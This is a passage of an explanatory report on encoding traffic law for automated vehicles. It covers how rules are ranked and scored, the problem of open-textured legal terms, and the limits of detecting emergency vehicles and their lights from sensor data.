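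$$2^N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\,k_i$$

The best rank is 1. If making room comes first, the stop line second and the solid line third, moving left keeps the first two rules and gets rank $8 - (4 + 2) = 2$. Pulling forward keeps the first and third rules and gets $8 - (4 + 1) = 3$. Waiting keeps the second and third and gets $8 - (2 + 1) = 5$.

Veer and colleagues turn the ranking of rules into a reward to avoid checking every combination of kept and broken rules. Keeping a rule adds more to the reward than keeping all the less important ones together. Their simulated car made a new plan seven to ten times a second. It stopped for a stationary vehicle if it was going slowly enough. Otherwise, it changed lanes, or used the shoulder if the next lane was occupied.

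These ranks treat crossing a line by an inch the same as driving right over it, although the reward uses the size of the margins to break ties. Halder and colleagues put the amounts into the ranking itself. They compare options on the most important rule first and look at the next one only if there is a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. This is called lexicographic order. Here are invented numbers for the running case:

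| | Delay to ambulance | Distance past stop line | Distance over solid line | Levels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 3.1 s | 0 | 0.8 m | 1, 0, 1 | 17 |
| Pull forward | 3.0 s | 3 m | 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 24 |
| Wait | 20 s | 0 | 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 48 |

If the exact amounts are compared, pulling forward is preferred because it saves the ambulance a tenth of a second, and the two lines don't affect the choice. Halder and colleagues consider this comparison far too sensitive, so they sort the amounts into levels. In this example, a delay of up to 5 seconds is level 1, up to 15 seconds is level 2, and anything longer is level 3. For distances, the limits are 1 meter and 5 meters. Pulling forward and moving left now tie on delay, and moving left is preferred because of the stop line.

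The levels also allow them to combine everything into a single number that preserves the order. With levels from 0 to 3, it is

$$\text{score} = 16 \times \text{delay} + 4 \times \text{stop line} + \text{solid line}$$

and the lowest score wins. A planner can then use standard methods for minimizing one number, and doesn't have to solve a separate problem for each rule.

The best option depends on the order of the rules and the limits of each level, which are easy to overlook. If the solid line ranks above the stop line, pulling forward scores 18 and moving left 20, so the best option changes. It also changes with the original order if level 1 for delay ends at 3.05 seconds instead of 5. If making room ranks last, the best option is to wait. In 10,000 random test problems, Halder and colleagues found that using more levels brought the results closer to the exact lexicographic order. However,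 more levels also let small differences decide the result again.

### Duties that arise from a breach

California bars ordinary vehicles from the block where a fire crew is working. A car that enters anyway should presumably get out again, and this second duty arises only because the driver has broken the first. Logicians call it a contrary-to-duty obligation. Standard deontic logic has trouble with such duties because it treats something as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, meaning one where all drivers keep all their duties. No ordinary car enters the block in those worlds, so they don't determine what a car should do once it has entered.

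Four reasonable statements are enough to cause a contradiction:

1. The car must not enter the block: $[O]\neg\,\text{enter}$.
2. It is obligatory that, if the car stays out, it doesn't turn around in the street, where it would delay arriving fire trucks: $[O](\neg\,\text{enter} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{turn})$.
3. If the car enters, it must turn around and leave: $\text{enter} \rightarrow [O]\,\text{turn}$.
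4. The car has entered.

The first two statements imply that the car must not turn around, and the last two imply that it must. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations, so the four statements can't all be true. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963.

Rewriting the third statement as $[O](\text{enter} \rightarrow \text{turn})$ removes the contradiction but makes the statement useless. In standard deontic logic, $[O]\neg\,\text{enter}$ already implies $[O](\text{enter} \rightarrow A)$ for any $A$, including parking in front of the hydrant.

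Defeasible deontic logic has an operator for this purpose, which Bhuiyan and colleagues credit to Governatori and Rotolo. It joins duties in a chain:

$$[O]\neg\,\text{enter} \ \otimes\ [O]\,\text{turn}$$

The car must not enter, and if it does, it must turn around. The second duty applies only if the car breaches the first, and turning around compensates for the breach but does not undo it.

Temporal logic avoids the puzzle because its formulas describe the car's position, not its obligations. A rule such as $\mathcal{G}(\text{in block} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,60]}\,\neg\,\text{in block})$ gives the car a minute to leave. But if an engineer joins this rule to the ban on entering with "and", the combined formula is false once the car enters, whether it leaves immediately or stays for an hour, so the monitor has to report the two rules separately.

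A rulebook could include a rule that measures time spent in the block, so that leaving sooner scores better. This works when leaving quickly is right. But if firefighters have laid a hose behind the car, the car should probably wait for directions, and the rule would favor driving over the hose unless a more important rule prevented it.

### Who should set the ranking

Research teams have ranked traffic rules in conflicting ways. Veer and colleagues put staying within the solid line just below avoiding collisions, and maintaining a minimum speed near the bottom, so their simulated car stops behind a stationary vehicle if it can. Halder and colleagues' example ranks making progress above staying in the lane, so the car drives around a broken-down vehicle. Neither ranking includes a duty toward ambulances, so a car following Veer and colleagues' list would not cross a solid line to make room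 for one.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would leave the remaining choices to manufacturers. In one of their experiments, a car traveling at 9.5 meters per second (21 mph) suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 meters ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, and can't avoid a crash. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the oncoming lane, where it has more room to brake and hits at a lower speed. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, as a manufacturer has a financial interest in doing, the car stays in its lane and hits at a higher speed.

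Aptiv gives its own engineers a larger role. According to Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, the company's team defines the foundational rules, and officials can use the resulting structure to guide regulations. Driving style would still vary by manufacturer. Both accounts give regulators a role, but in Aptiv's the company defines its rules first, and the cars would follow its ranking until regulators acted.

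Halder and colleagues suggest another option, in which a remote safety operator or an automated checking system approves each deliberate violation individually, and the car otherwise performs a fail-safe maneuver that at least avoids a collision. At the red light, that maneuver would probably be to stay put, with the ambulance stuck behind. Remote staff also make mistakes, as in the Austin school bus case of January 2026.

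Censi and colleagues consider it possible to learn some priorities between rules from data. This looks unwise for duties toward emergency vehicles. Many drivers in the AAA Foundation's recordings ignored the move-over duty, so a ranking learned from their behavior could place that duty far too low.

The case for having a public authority rank the rules is strongest where two legal duties conflict, because a company that ranks them is in effect deciding which law its cars will break. Ranking them may also be manageable. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules, and estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A regulator could rank the groups and leave most of the order within them to manufacturers. For the car at the red light, one sentence of law could be enough to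 state which line a driver may cross to let an ambulance through, and how far.

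## Legal terms that resist exact definition

Even if a regulator ranked every rule, a monitor would still have to decide whether a driver had followed each one. Michigan requires "due care and caution" of drivers passing a stopped emergency vehicle, and Virginia requires a lane change only if it is reasonable, but neither standard is given as a measurement. Part of the difficulty is what philosophers and lawyers call open texture: however carefully someone defines a term, an unforeseen case can leave it unclear whether the term applies.

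The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) restate his idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, where a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither past usage nor the facts determine whether the predicate applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Speakers could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing anyone has previously said about cats settles which is correct.

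Suppose a police drone the size of a suitcase lands on the shoulder, blue lights flashing, to film a crash. Virginia's move-over law applies to a stationary "vehicle" with such lights. The legislators had patrol cars and trucks in mind, so a passing driver may know everything about the drone and still not know whether the law requires a lane change.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) applied the idea to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but an electric toy car shares only some of its features. Lawmakers can't settle all such cases in advance because they don't know what combinations of facts will arise, and so they haven't decided what they want in each. Whoever wrote the park rule preferred quiet to cars, but may never have weighed quiet against children's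 fun. The official who rules on the toy car has to choose between them, which makes the rule more definite.

### Open texture and four similar problems

Researchers in AI and law often use the term more broadly. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) include vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract terms. An engineer needs to separate these problems because they have different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
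|---|---|---|
| Open texture | The crew has switched off its lights, but a hose still lies across the road. Is this still an emergency scene? | A decision about the new kind of case |
| Vagueness | A "reasonable and prudent speed" has no exact upper limit | A number |
| Ambiguity | In "slow down and change lanes if safe", the last two words may apply to both actions or only to the second | Clearer drafting |
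| Delegated discretion | "Due caution" leaves the driver to weigh the risks, and a court may later disagree | A judgment by whoever has the authority |
| Missing common sense | Changing lanes is not "safe" if a paramedic is kneeling in the next lane | More knowledge in the machine |

Flashing lights, responders and a blocked road usually occur together, so people have to decide which of them makes a place an emergency scene only when some are present without the others. Shapiro and Roberts describe the same pattern with an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" worked well while the woman who produced the egg normally also carried and raised the child. Once medicine could divide these roles among three women, asking which of them was the real mother became fruitless.

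Waismann held that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture. In Shapiro and Roberts' example, people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 meters. Michigan similarly requires drivers to go at least 10 mph below the limit, but the 10 mph figure doesn't help with the police drone.

The boundary between open texture and vagueness is disputed. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and that he did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Engineers need that separation because an automated car can lack a fact even when the law is clear, as when its camera can't make out whether a patrol car's lights are on.

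Legislatures often delegate discretion on purpose. Hart describes two ways they can do this. A legislature can set a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and have an agency write detailed rules for each industry. Or it can require reasonable care and let courts correct people's judgments afterward, so a driver may learn what the law required only after the event.

### The argument that traffic law can't be fully formalized

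Open texture and discretion together suggest an argument against the whole project:

1. Traffic duties use open terms.
2. Someone with authority settles case by case how those terms apply.
3. A formula fixes their application in advance.
4. Therefore, any formula will reject some lawful driving or accept some unlawful driving.

Hart argues that although fixing a rule's meaning makes the rule predictable, it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

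Many traffic duties use open terms, but to very different degrees. Hart says it doesn't matter which side of the road a country chooses, as long as everyone knows which it is, and few circumstances justify an exception. In Waismann's strict sense, nearly every word for a physical thing is open. However, *Rethinking Hart*, by Zeifert, calls Waismann's examples extravagant, and a formula that failed only in cases as unusual as suitcase-sized drones would still be excellent. The argument that traffic duties use open terms is much stronger for "due care", which drivers have to interpret every day.

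In a lecture published in 1958 and excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*, Hart said that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by debatable cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but perhaps a rule against vehicles in the park was not meant to exclude it. If Fuller was right, even a term with a clear meaning can need an exception because of the rule's purpose.

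Courts often settle what a legal term means for a whole class of cases at once, and engineers can then include the ruling in the formalized rules. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms* (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, 2025) gives a German example in which an object blocks an automated car's lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. The traffic code lets drivers pass an obstacle if they give way to oncoming vehicles, but a separate provision forbids them to cross a solid line. Literal formulas for the two provisions imply that the car must wait.

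That answer is wrong, because German courts allow drivers to cross a solid line to pass an obstacle. This exception isn't in the text of the code, and it depends on what the object is. A vehicle that is moving, or has stopped only because of traffic, is not an obstacle. Going around it counts as overtaking, for which the courts make no such exception. A formula could include all of this, but only if its author reads the rulings as well as the code.

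Hart also warns against exaggerating the role of officials. People apply most legal rules to themselves, without asking anyone for a decision.

A formula that contains a predicate called "due care" without defining it does not settle in advance how the term applies. But a monitor needs a true or false value for that predicate, so whoever writes the code that computes it has to decide when it is true.

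Programmers make such choices even when the legal term looks exact. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same driving data. They had exact figures for the car's speed and the limits, and they didn't have to judge the driver's reasons, which don't matter for a strict liability offense like speeding, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains. Their programs still issued different numbers of tickets, which the researchers attributed to assumptions and legal interpretations, such as whether to penalize every violation or tolerate small ones. Only one programmer said she would want to drive on roads policed by her own program, and she wanted a secret exemption.

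Much of that disagreement was about how strictly to enforce the limit, not about what "speed limit" means. Anyone writing a monitor faces the same question, because a car that exceeds the limit by 1 mph for half a second violates the formula.

The conclusion follows for a formula that has to decide every case, if courts sometimes depart from the choice built into it. But a monitor could also have a third verdict, "undecided". For Michigan's move-over law, it could report a violation whenever a driver who has had time to slow down is going too fast, and refer doubts about "due care" to a person. The argument therefore rules out complete formalization but not partial formalization. It also doesn't show how often a formula would be wrong.

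In Hart's comparison with games, players can keep score before there is an official scorer, and they usually agree. Once a game has a scorer, the scorer's count is final, but it is still an attempt to apply the scoring rule, which the players can go on applying too. Like the players, a monitor can apply a legal rule correctly nearly all the time, even though a court can overrule it.

### A threshold for "safe to change lanes"

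Suppose an engineer decides that moving over is safe if the next vehicle in the other lane is at least 30 meters behind. This is easy to check, but it makes mistakes in both directions. The engineer then tries a second rule, based on how hard the vehicle behind would have to brake:

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(g - \Delta v\,t_r)}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is how much faster that vehicle is going, $g$ is the gap and $t_r$ is its driver's reaction time, taken as one second. The second rule accepts a lane change if $a$ is at most 2 meters per second squared, the limit above which Maierhofer and colleagues call braking abrupt. All the numbers in the table are invented:

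| Situation | Speed difference | Gap | 30-meter rule | Braking needed | Braking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver has slowed to 15 m/s for a patrol car, and the next lane is moving at 30 m/s | 15 m/s | 40 m | safe | 4.5 m/s² | unsafe |
| Both lanes are crawling at 5 m/s | 0 | 10 m | unsafe | 0 | safe |
| The road is icy | 10 m/s | 38 m | safe | 1.8 m/s² | safe |
| A paramedic steps into the driver's lane | 10 m/s | 30 m | safe | 2.5 m/s² | unsafe |

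In the first situation, the 30-meter rule allows a dangerous move. If the driver behind took two seconds to react instead of one, they would have to brake at over 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. In the second, the rule forbids an ordinary merge in slow traffic. No other distance would work for both, because the threshold would have to be above 40 meters to forbid the first move and no more than 10 meters to allow the second.

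These mistakes also affect the move-over duty, which excuses drivers who can't change lanes. In the crawling traffic, a monitor using the 30-meter rule would treat the next lane as blocked and excuse a driver who had no good reason to stay beside the patrol car. In the fast traffic, it would treat the lane as free and report a violation by a driver who sensibly stayed in their lane.

The braking rule gets both of these cases right but the other two wrong. On ice, the vehicle behind may be able to brake at only about 1 m/s², so it would need 50 meters to lose the extra speed, but it has only 28 left after its driver reacts. The engineer can fix this by measuring the road's grip, but better measurement won't help in the paramedic's case. Forcing another driver to brake hard is normally wrong, but a court would probably accept it here because the alternative may be hitting a person. The engineer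 can add an exception only after thinking of the case and deciding which risk matters more.

### Prakken's study of Dutch traffic law

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken examined how far a real traffic code has these problems. Dutch drivers are subject mainly to the Road Traffic Act and to a more detailed set of regulations that ranks below it. Prakken looked for five features that usually make law hard for computers:

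| Feature | What Dutch traffic law contains | How hard it is to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Explicit ones, such as not having to keep right in a motorway traffic jam, and an implicit one for danger | Easy if explicit |
| Conflicts between rules | Priority rules: officials' directions override signs, and signs override general rules | Mostly solved by existing logics |
| Open and vague terms | Keep right "as much as possible"; use the shoulder only in an emergency; stop at a yellow light unless this is not reasonably possible | Someone has to choose a working definition |
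| Changes in the law | A modest body of rules, seldom amended | Easy |
| Common sense | Give way to people who move with difficulty; don't cut across a funeral procession | Easy for people, hard for machines |

The regulations are fairly precise, because road users have to coordinate quickly and can't reason from first principles. The Act is more open. Its Article 5 forbids behavior that causes or may cause danger, or that impedes traffic. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and overrides specific rules when following them would be dangerous. An engineer can't list in advance every situation in which it applies.

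Under Dutch civil liability law, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist has to pay unless the accident was due to force majeure, even if the driver broke no traffic rule. Courts seldom accept this defense, and almost never when the victim is under 14. A sensible driver therefore has to anticipate other people's mistakes, but the case law offers few general rules about how far to go.

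Prakken compared three ways to design a law-abiding car:

- *Regimentation*: engineers build the car so that it can't behave unlawfully, and check this in advance. This gives the strongest guarantee, but it becomes less useful as situations become harder to predict.
- *Reasoning*: the car works out what the law requires while driving. Existing logics can handle the exceptions and priorities, but they can't recognize that a situation needs an exception nobody programmed.
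- *Training*: the car learns lawful behavior from many examples. It may cope with a wider range of situations, but engineers can only test its behavior, not guarantee it.

All three need a formal version of the law. Even when a car uses a learned driving policy, engineers need a formal version to check its behavior against and to update when the law changes. They can't link each behavior to a single article, because whether the behavior is lawful often depends on which rules take priority.

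Prakken concluded that logic largely suits the structure of traffic law but can't deal with open terms or the need for new exceptions. He saw more promise in having government and industry, perhaps with insurers, develop standards for how cars should behave. For this, engineers need a policy that complies with an open term, but not the term's full legal meaning. If a car leaves far more room than the law requires, its designers don't have to find out exactly where the legal limit lies. A monitor that checks whether other drivers comply does need an exact limit, since some of them will drive close to it.

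The study is conceptual and didn't test any system. Its finding that traffic law rarely changes doesn't apply to US move-over laws, which many states have recently extended. But its division between structure and interpretation fits the German solid-line case well, where the exception is easy to write once someone knows what the courts have decided.

### Seven ways to handle open terms

Someone has to interpret an open term, and the proposals differ mainly in who does it and when:

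| Strategy | Who interprets the term | When |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Engineer or regulator | Before the drive |
| Conservative reading | Engineer | Before the drive |
| Expert panel | Officials, companies and other experts | Before the drive |
| Reasoning from precedents | Courts, then whoever compares the cases | Before or during the drive |
| Judging component | A program that hears the car's reasons | After the act |
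| Language model | The model | Before or during the drive |
| New rules for machines | Legislature or regulator | Before the drive |

**Numerical thresholds** lose accuracy in unusual cases, and choosing the number is partly a political decision. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales began consulting on driving rules for automated vehicles in November 2018. One respondent, Driverless Futures, argued that cars would need a figure for how much room to give cyclists and pedestrians, and that choosing it would be neither value-free nor objective. Colorado's move-over law makes its number only a presumption, so a court can correct it in an unusual case, but a monitor still can't identify those cases.

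**Conservative readings** make a vehicle somewhat less useful and sometimes cause it to break another rule. Prakken describes a Google car that police stopped in California for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety, but state law forbids driving slowly enough to impede traffic. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, told the Law Commissions that the safest vehicle "never leaves the garage". Other road users may also exploit a cautious car. Charles Fox, who studies how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact, argued that if people learn that a car will always give way, they will take priority every time.

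The approach works best when the cautious action has few drawbacks. Slowing to 40 mph where Michigan requires drivers to slow to 45 is usually harmless. But no reading of "if safe" in a move-over law is cautious in every respect, because under a strict reading the car stays close to the responders, and under a loose one it moves into traffic.

**Expert panels** are slow, and experts may not agree. After the consultation, the Law Commission asked the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could discuss road rules, including how to interpret indeterminate terms. Of the 93 respondents on this subject, 41 wanted more collaboration and 4 opposed it, according to the Scottish Law Commission. One opponent worried that companies would come to control their regulators.

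The same consultation asked whether an automated car should ever mount the sidewalk. Of 124 respondents, 56% said it should be able to, to let an emergency vehicle pass. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% said it never should, and one person pointed out that deaf and blind pedestrians might not know an emergency vehicle was coming. A panel could turn either view into a rule, but technical expertise can't settle the disagreement over who should bear the risk.

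**Reasoning from precedents** does not cover every situation. AI and law researchers have built programs that compare a new case with decided ones and construct arguments for each side. Prakken doubted that a car could use them, because it has no opponent to argue with and needs a usable answer at once. Statistical learning from past cases would need many consistent decisions and a stable list of relevant factors, and Dutch traffic cases provide neither. Engineers can still use precedents at the design stage to find exceptions like the German one and to create test scenarios.

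If **a judging component** decides afterward whether a violation is excused, the car cannot be certain of the outcome when it acts. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), encode junction rules from the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into a logic program. The vehicle checks its intended action against the rules, and detectors such as speed cameras report violations. A "validator", in the role of a police officer or judge, then receives the vehicle's account of the situation and decides whether mitigating circumstances excuse the violation.

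Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list every exception, so they add a general one that applies if the vehicle "has the justification that a justification", where "a justification" stands for any reason. As written, this exception covers both a car whose passenger is late and a car making way for an ambulance. The validator is supposed to distinguish the two, but the paper gives no method for weighing reasons.

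Penalties discourage the vehicle from breaking rules too readily. It starts with a stock of points and a number for its willingness to take risks. If it breaks a rule, the new willingness is

$$b' = b - \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{points}}\,b$$

With 12 points, a penalty of 3 and a willingness of 0.8, the result is 0.6, and 9 points remain. The vehicle also applies rules more flexibly when it detects no one it might hit. This would be dangerous near a stopped school bus, where children may be hidden. Sartor and Wyner assume the sensors are right, call this part a proof of concept and leave measuring the system's performance to future work.

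**Language models** can interpret "if safe" for a particular scene without anyone setting a threshold. However, NeuroSTAR's generators often produced conflicting interpretations of a Virginia section, and no court has to accept a model's reading. A more modest use is to have the model find the open terms and let people interpret them. Guitton and colleagues propose language models for that first step. *The challenge of open-texture in law* suggests measuring how much open texture a document contains, to help judge whether encoding it is feasible. For a move-over statute, this could give lawyers a short list of phrases to settle before an engineer writes any formulas.

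**New rules for machines** depart from the principle that everyone on the road follows the same law. British insurers told the Law Commissions that separate rules could confuse road users and make roads less safe. The law firm Mills & Reeve replied, in effect, that making automated cars imitate human drivers was like designing the first automobiles to behave like horses.

New rules can also move the imprecision somewhere else. The self-driving company FiveAI suggested that a digital highway code could cap the risk of harming a pedestrian and leave the method to developers. The cap would be exact, but developers would have to estimate the risk, and two developers could get different estimates for the same maneuver. According to Out-Law News, FiveAI also wanted the code to cover when a car may cross the center line to avoid an obstruction and what it should do at broken traffic lights. The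 Law Commission thought that a digital map of road rules would not be enough by itself, and that policymakers and developers would have to work together on exceptions.

California's electronic messages to robotaxi companies mark the area to avoid, so a car outside it has less to interpret and doesn't have to decide what counts as an emergency scene. A car already inside may still have to decide, for example, whether to cross a fire hose to get out.

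## Recognizing from sensor data that a duty applies

To apply the formula for Michigan's move-over duty, a monitor needs a value for the predicate "a stationary authorized vehicle with flashing lights is near". The car's software has to work out that value using only camera images, distance measurements and perhaps sound, a step researchers call grounding. If grounding produces the wrong value, even a correct formula gives the wrong verdict.

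| Part of the trigger | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is there | Camera, radar or lidar (laser ranging) | Glare, distance, traffic in between |
| It is stationary | Its position at several moments | The observing car is moving too |
| Its warning lights are flashing | Several successive images | Every bulb may be dark in a single image |
| It is near, and on this side of any median | Distances, lanes, a map | Errors of one lane change the answer |
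| The law protects this kind of vehicle | Shape, markings, light color and the statute | The list differs by state |

A camera alone cannot determine whether a vehicle is legally protected. A tow truck with flashing amber lights looks the same in Denver and in Washington, but Colorado's move-over law covers it, while DC's did not when Benedick and colleagues compared the laws. A network trained to output "protected vehicle" would need retraining for every state and after every amendment. It is more practical to train the network to recognize visual facts (tow truck, amber lights, flashing) and use a separate table for each state to convert them into the legal category.

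Authorization to use emergency lights isn't visible either. For its experiments, *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) used a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashers from an online shop. A camera could confirm that the lights were flashing, but not whether the car had any official status.

### Scene graphs

Many monitors first build a scene graph, whose nodes are the objects in view and whose labeled arrows are the relations between them, such as "patrol car, ahead of, this car". *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2024) introduced a framework that extracts these graphs from sensor data, with a language for writing driving rules about them. A predicate can then be checked by querying the graph, for example to find out whether any arrow places a patrol car in the adjacent lane.

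An answer drawn from a scene graph is only as reliable as the graph. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, started with an open-source graph generator that assumes exactly three lanes and always puts the observing car in the middle one. It would assign a patrol car on the right shoulder to the right lane. Using the camera alone, they identified which recorded drives included a stretch of following another vehicle within 30 meters with a balanced accuracy of 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding recorded positions and detailed maps raised the score to 0.82.

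Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, represent the rule itself as a graph. An abstract scene graph is a pair $(G_A, D)$, where $G_A$ is a pattern of objects and relations and $D$ is a set of conditions on their properties. In one example, the car must start braking when it is at most 20 meters from a static obstacle. The pattern contains the car and the obstacle, and the conditions include an obstacle speed of zero. A monitor searches the current scene graph for a part that includes the car and has the same shape as the pattern, then checks the conditions on the matched objects.

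People without training in logic can read such a drawing, which would help lawyers check it. But the method is a research preview, and it relies on another program to produce a correct scene graph. The search is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on large graphs, and Saxena and colleagues accept that this limits the method's use during driving.

Their algorithm also assumes that at most one part of the scene fits the pattern. If a broken-down car and a patrol car are both on the shoulder, the search may match the broken-down car, find no flashing lights on it and stop. The algorithm also returns "false" when nothing fits, which they interpret as a violation. A car on an empty road would therefore violate the rule about obstacles, whereas under vacuous satisfaction it would comply. An engineer could avoid this by drawing the trigger and the response as separate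 graphs and connecting them with "if … then".

### Networks that stand in for a predicate

Nobody can define a stop sign by listing every arrangement of pixels that shows one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a second network to recognize the sign and using its output in the rule. If $f$ is the driving network, $g$ the sign detector and $x$ the camera image, the rule is

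$$g(x) = \text{yes} \rightarrow f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

A verification program translates both networks into equations and searches for an image that breaks the rule. If none exists, the program has proved that the rule holds for every possible image, which testing cannot do.

The proof relies on the detector $g$ to determine whether the duty applies. If $g$ misses an ambulance at night, the rule's "if" condition is false, and the driving network $f$ may ignore the ambulance without breaking the formal rule. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply official detectors. Each legal predicate would then have one public definition, but any errors in it would affect every manufacturer.

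They proved a simple rule of this kind for networks that classify traffic signs, but the images were only 16 by 16 pixels and each classifier had only 36 hidden neurons. They think the low resolution may explain why the proofs succeeded. On handwritten digits, they found a counterexample in nearly every attempt to prove such a rule.

### Asking a vision-language model

An engineer can also show an image to a vision-language model and ask whether the predicate is true. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues had models list facts such as "vehicle, within 25 meters, this car" and passed those facts to temporal-logic monitors. Further training on driving scenes raised one model's F1 score from 0.56 to 0.93. On 199 recorded drives, the monitors found 27 of the 34 violations that exact position data revealed, and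 reported four that weren't real. The model's vocabulary covered vehicles, people and bicycles, so these monitors couldn't tell a patrol car from any other car.

Ramdhan and colleagues directly tested whether a model could recognize a legal trigger, the extended stop sign on a school bus. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for each image of a drive with a school bus in it, whether the sign was extended. They used 850 drives of 15 seconds each without an extended sign and seven dashcam videos with one. The model found the sign in all seven videos but also wrongly reported an extended sign in a seventh of the 850 drives.

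The false-alarm rate was 0.8%, but only 54 of the 857 recordings had a school bus in view. The bus's sign was folded in 47 of those, and the model raised a false alarm in 7 of the 47, or about 15%. It struggled with signs that were visible but not extended. The seven recordings with an extended sign were also easy ones, because the team had chosen steady videos in which a person could clearly see the sign.

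Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, show how a single accuracy figure can hide such errors. They put yes-or-no driving questions to six fairly small open models. On questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was about equally reliable whether the right answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM got 86% right when the answer was no and only 44% when it was yes. If used to detect the conditions that trigger a duty, SmolVLM would therefore miss more than half of the cases. The models also performed near chance on negated questions and gave confident answers when they had no image. Larger models may do better, but testing with a blank image takes little effort and is worth doing for any model.

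### Error rates for emergency lights and sirens

Specialized detectors are the main alternative. *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 94.1% (the share of real cases found) and a precision of 94.7% (the share of detections that were real). For individual clusters of lights, raising the confidence threshold for reporting a detection from 0.50 to 0.75 increased precision from 94.9% to 99.9% but cut recall from 87.9% to 61%.

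The system, which uses wide-angle cameras, detected lights up to 70 meters (230 feet) away. A car at 55 mph that first detected a patrol car at that distance would have about 0.4 seconds before reaching the 200-foot mark assumed in the Michigan formula. The precision figure is also hard to apply to ordinary driving because the images came from online videos of European emergency vehicles, so the detector had few chances to mistake something else for one.

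*Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues, 2022) describes how the self-driving company Aurora used recordings from its own fleet to detect emergency vehicles with flashing lights. Emergency vehicles made up 3.4% of the vehicles in the recordings. Even when their lights were flashing, every bulb was dark in 8.2% of the images. The system therefore keeps its last 25 judgments of each vehicle and reports an active emergency vehicle only if more than half are positive. Compared with accepting any positive judgment, this raised precision by about 10% with almost no loss of recall. Requiring 70% to be positive reduced recall by a fifth. Fan and colleagues published only relative changes, which don't show how often the system fails.

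Brake lights, sun reflections and flashing construction vehicles caused many of the difficult false alarms. The construction vehicles counted as false alarms only because the team classified everything other than police cars, ambulances and fire trucks as a single category. Virginia's move-over duty covers vehicles with amber lights outside work zones, so some of those alarms would have been correct under Virginia law.

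In *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) detected sirens with 99.16% recall at 10 to 50 meters, using two microphones. The median error was about 10 degrees in direction and 9 meters in distance. Recall doesn't measure how often the system reports a siren that isn't there. Fan and colleagues also point out that wind noise makes listening much less reliable at highway speeds.

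A car needs a positive result from both detectors under Virginia's siren law, but from only one under Colorado's. If the published recall rates held on the road and the errors were independent, a car would detect both signals 93% of the time and at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. A car applying Colorado's law misses fewer ambulances, but a false alarm from either detector is enough to make it conclude that the duty applies.

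### Flashing lights and the Tesla crashes

Emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for software to detect. Feldman and colleagues filmed a Honda Civic with emergency flashers using the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, then ran standard object detectors on the video. One detector's confidence that the object was a car was 0.98 in an image with the flashers off and 0.03 in one with them on. In another recording, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate at which the lights flashed.

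The effect appeared with all seven driver-assistance cameras tested and was worse in the dark. Tracking software, which follows an object from one image to the next, didn't compensate for the lost detections. A system that must find a vehicle before examining its lights may therefore never examine them. Lidar and radar should help, since they don't depend on the camera image.

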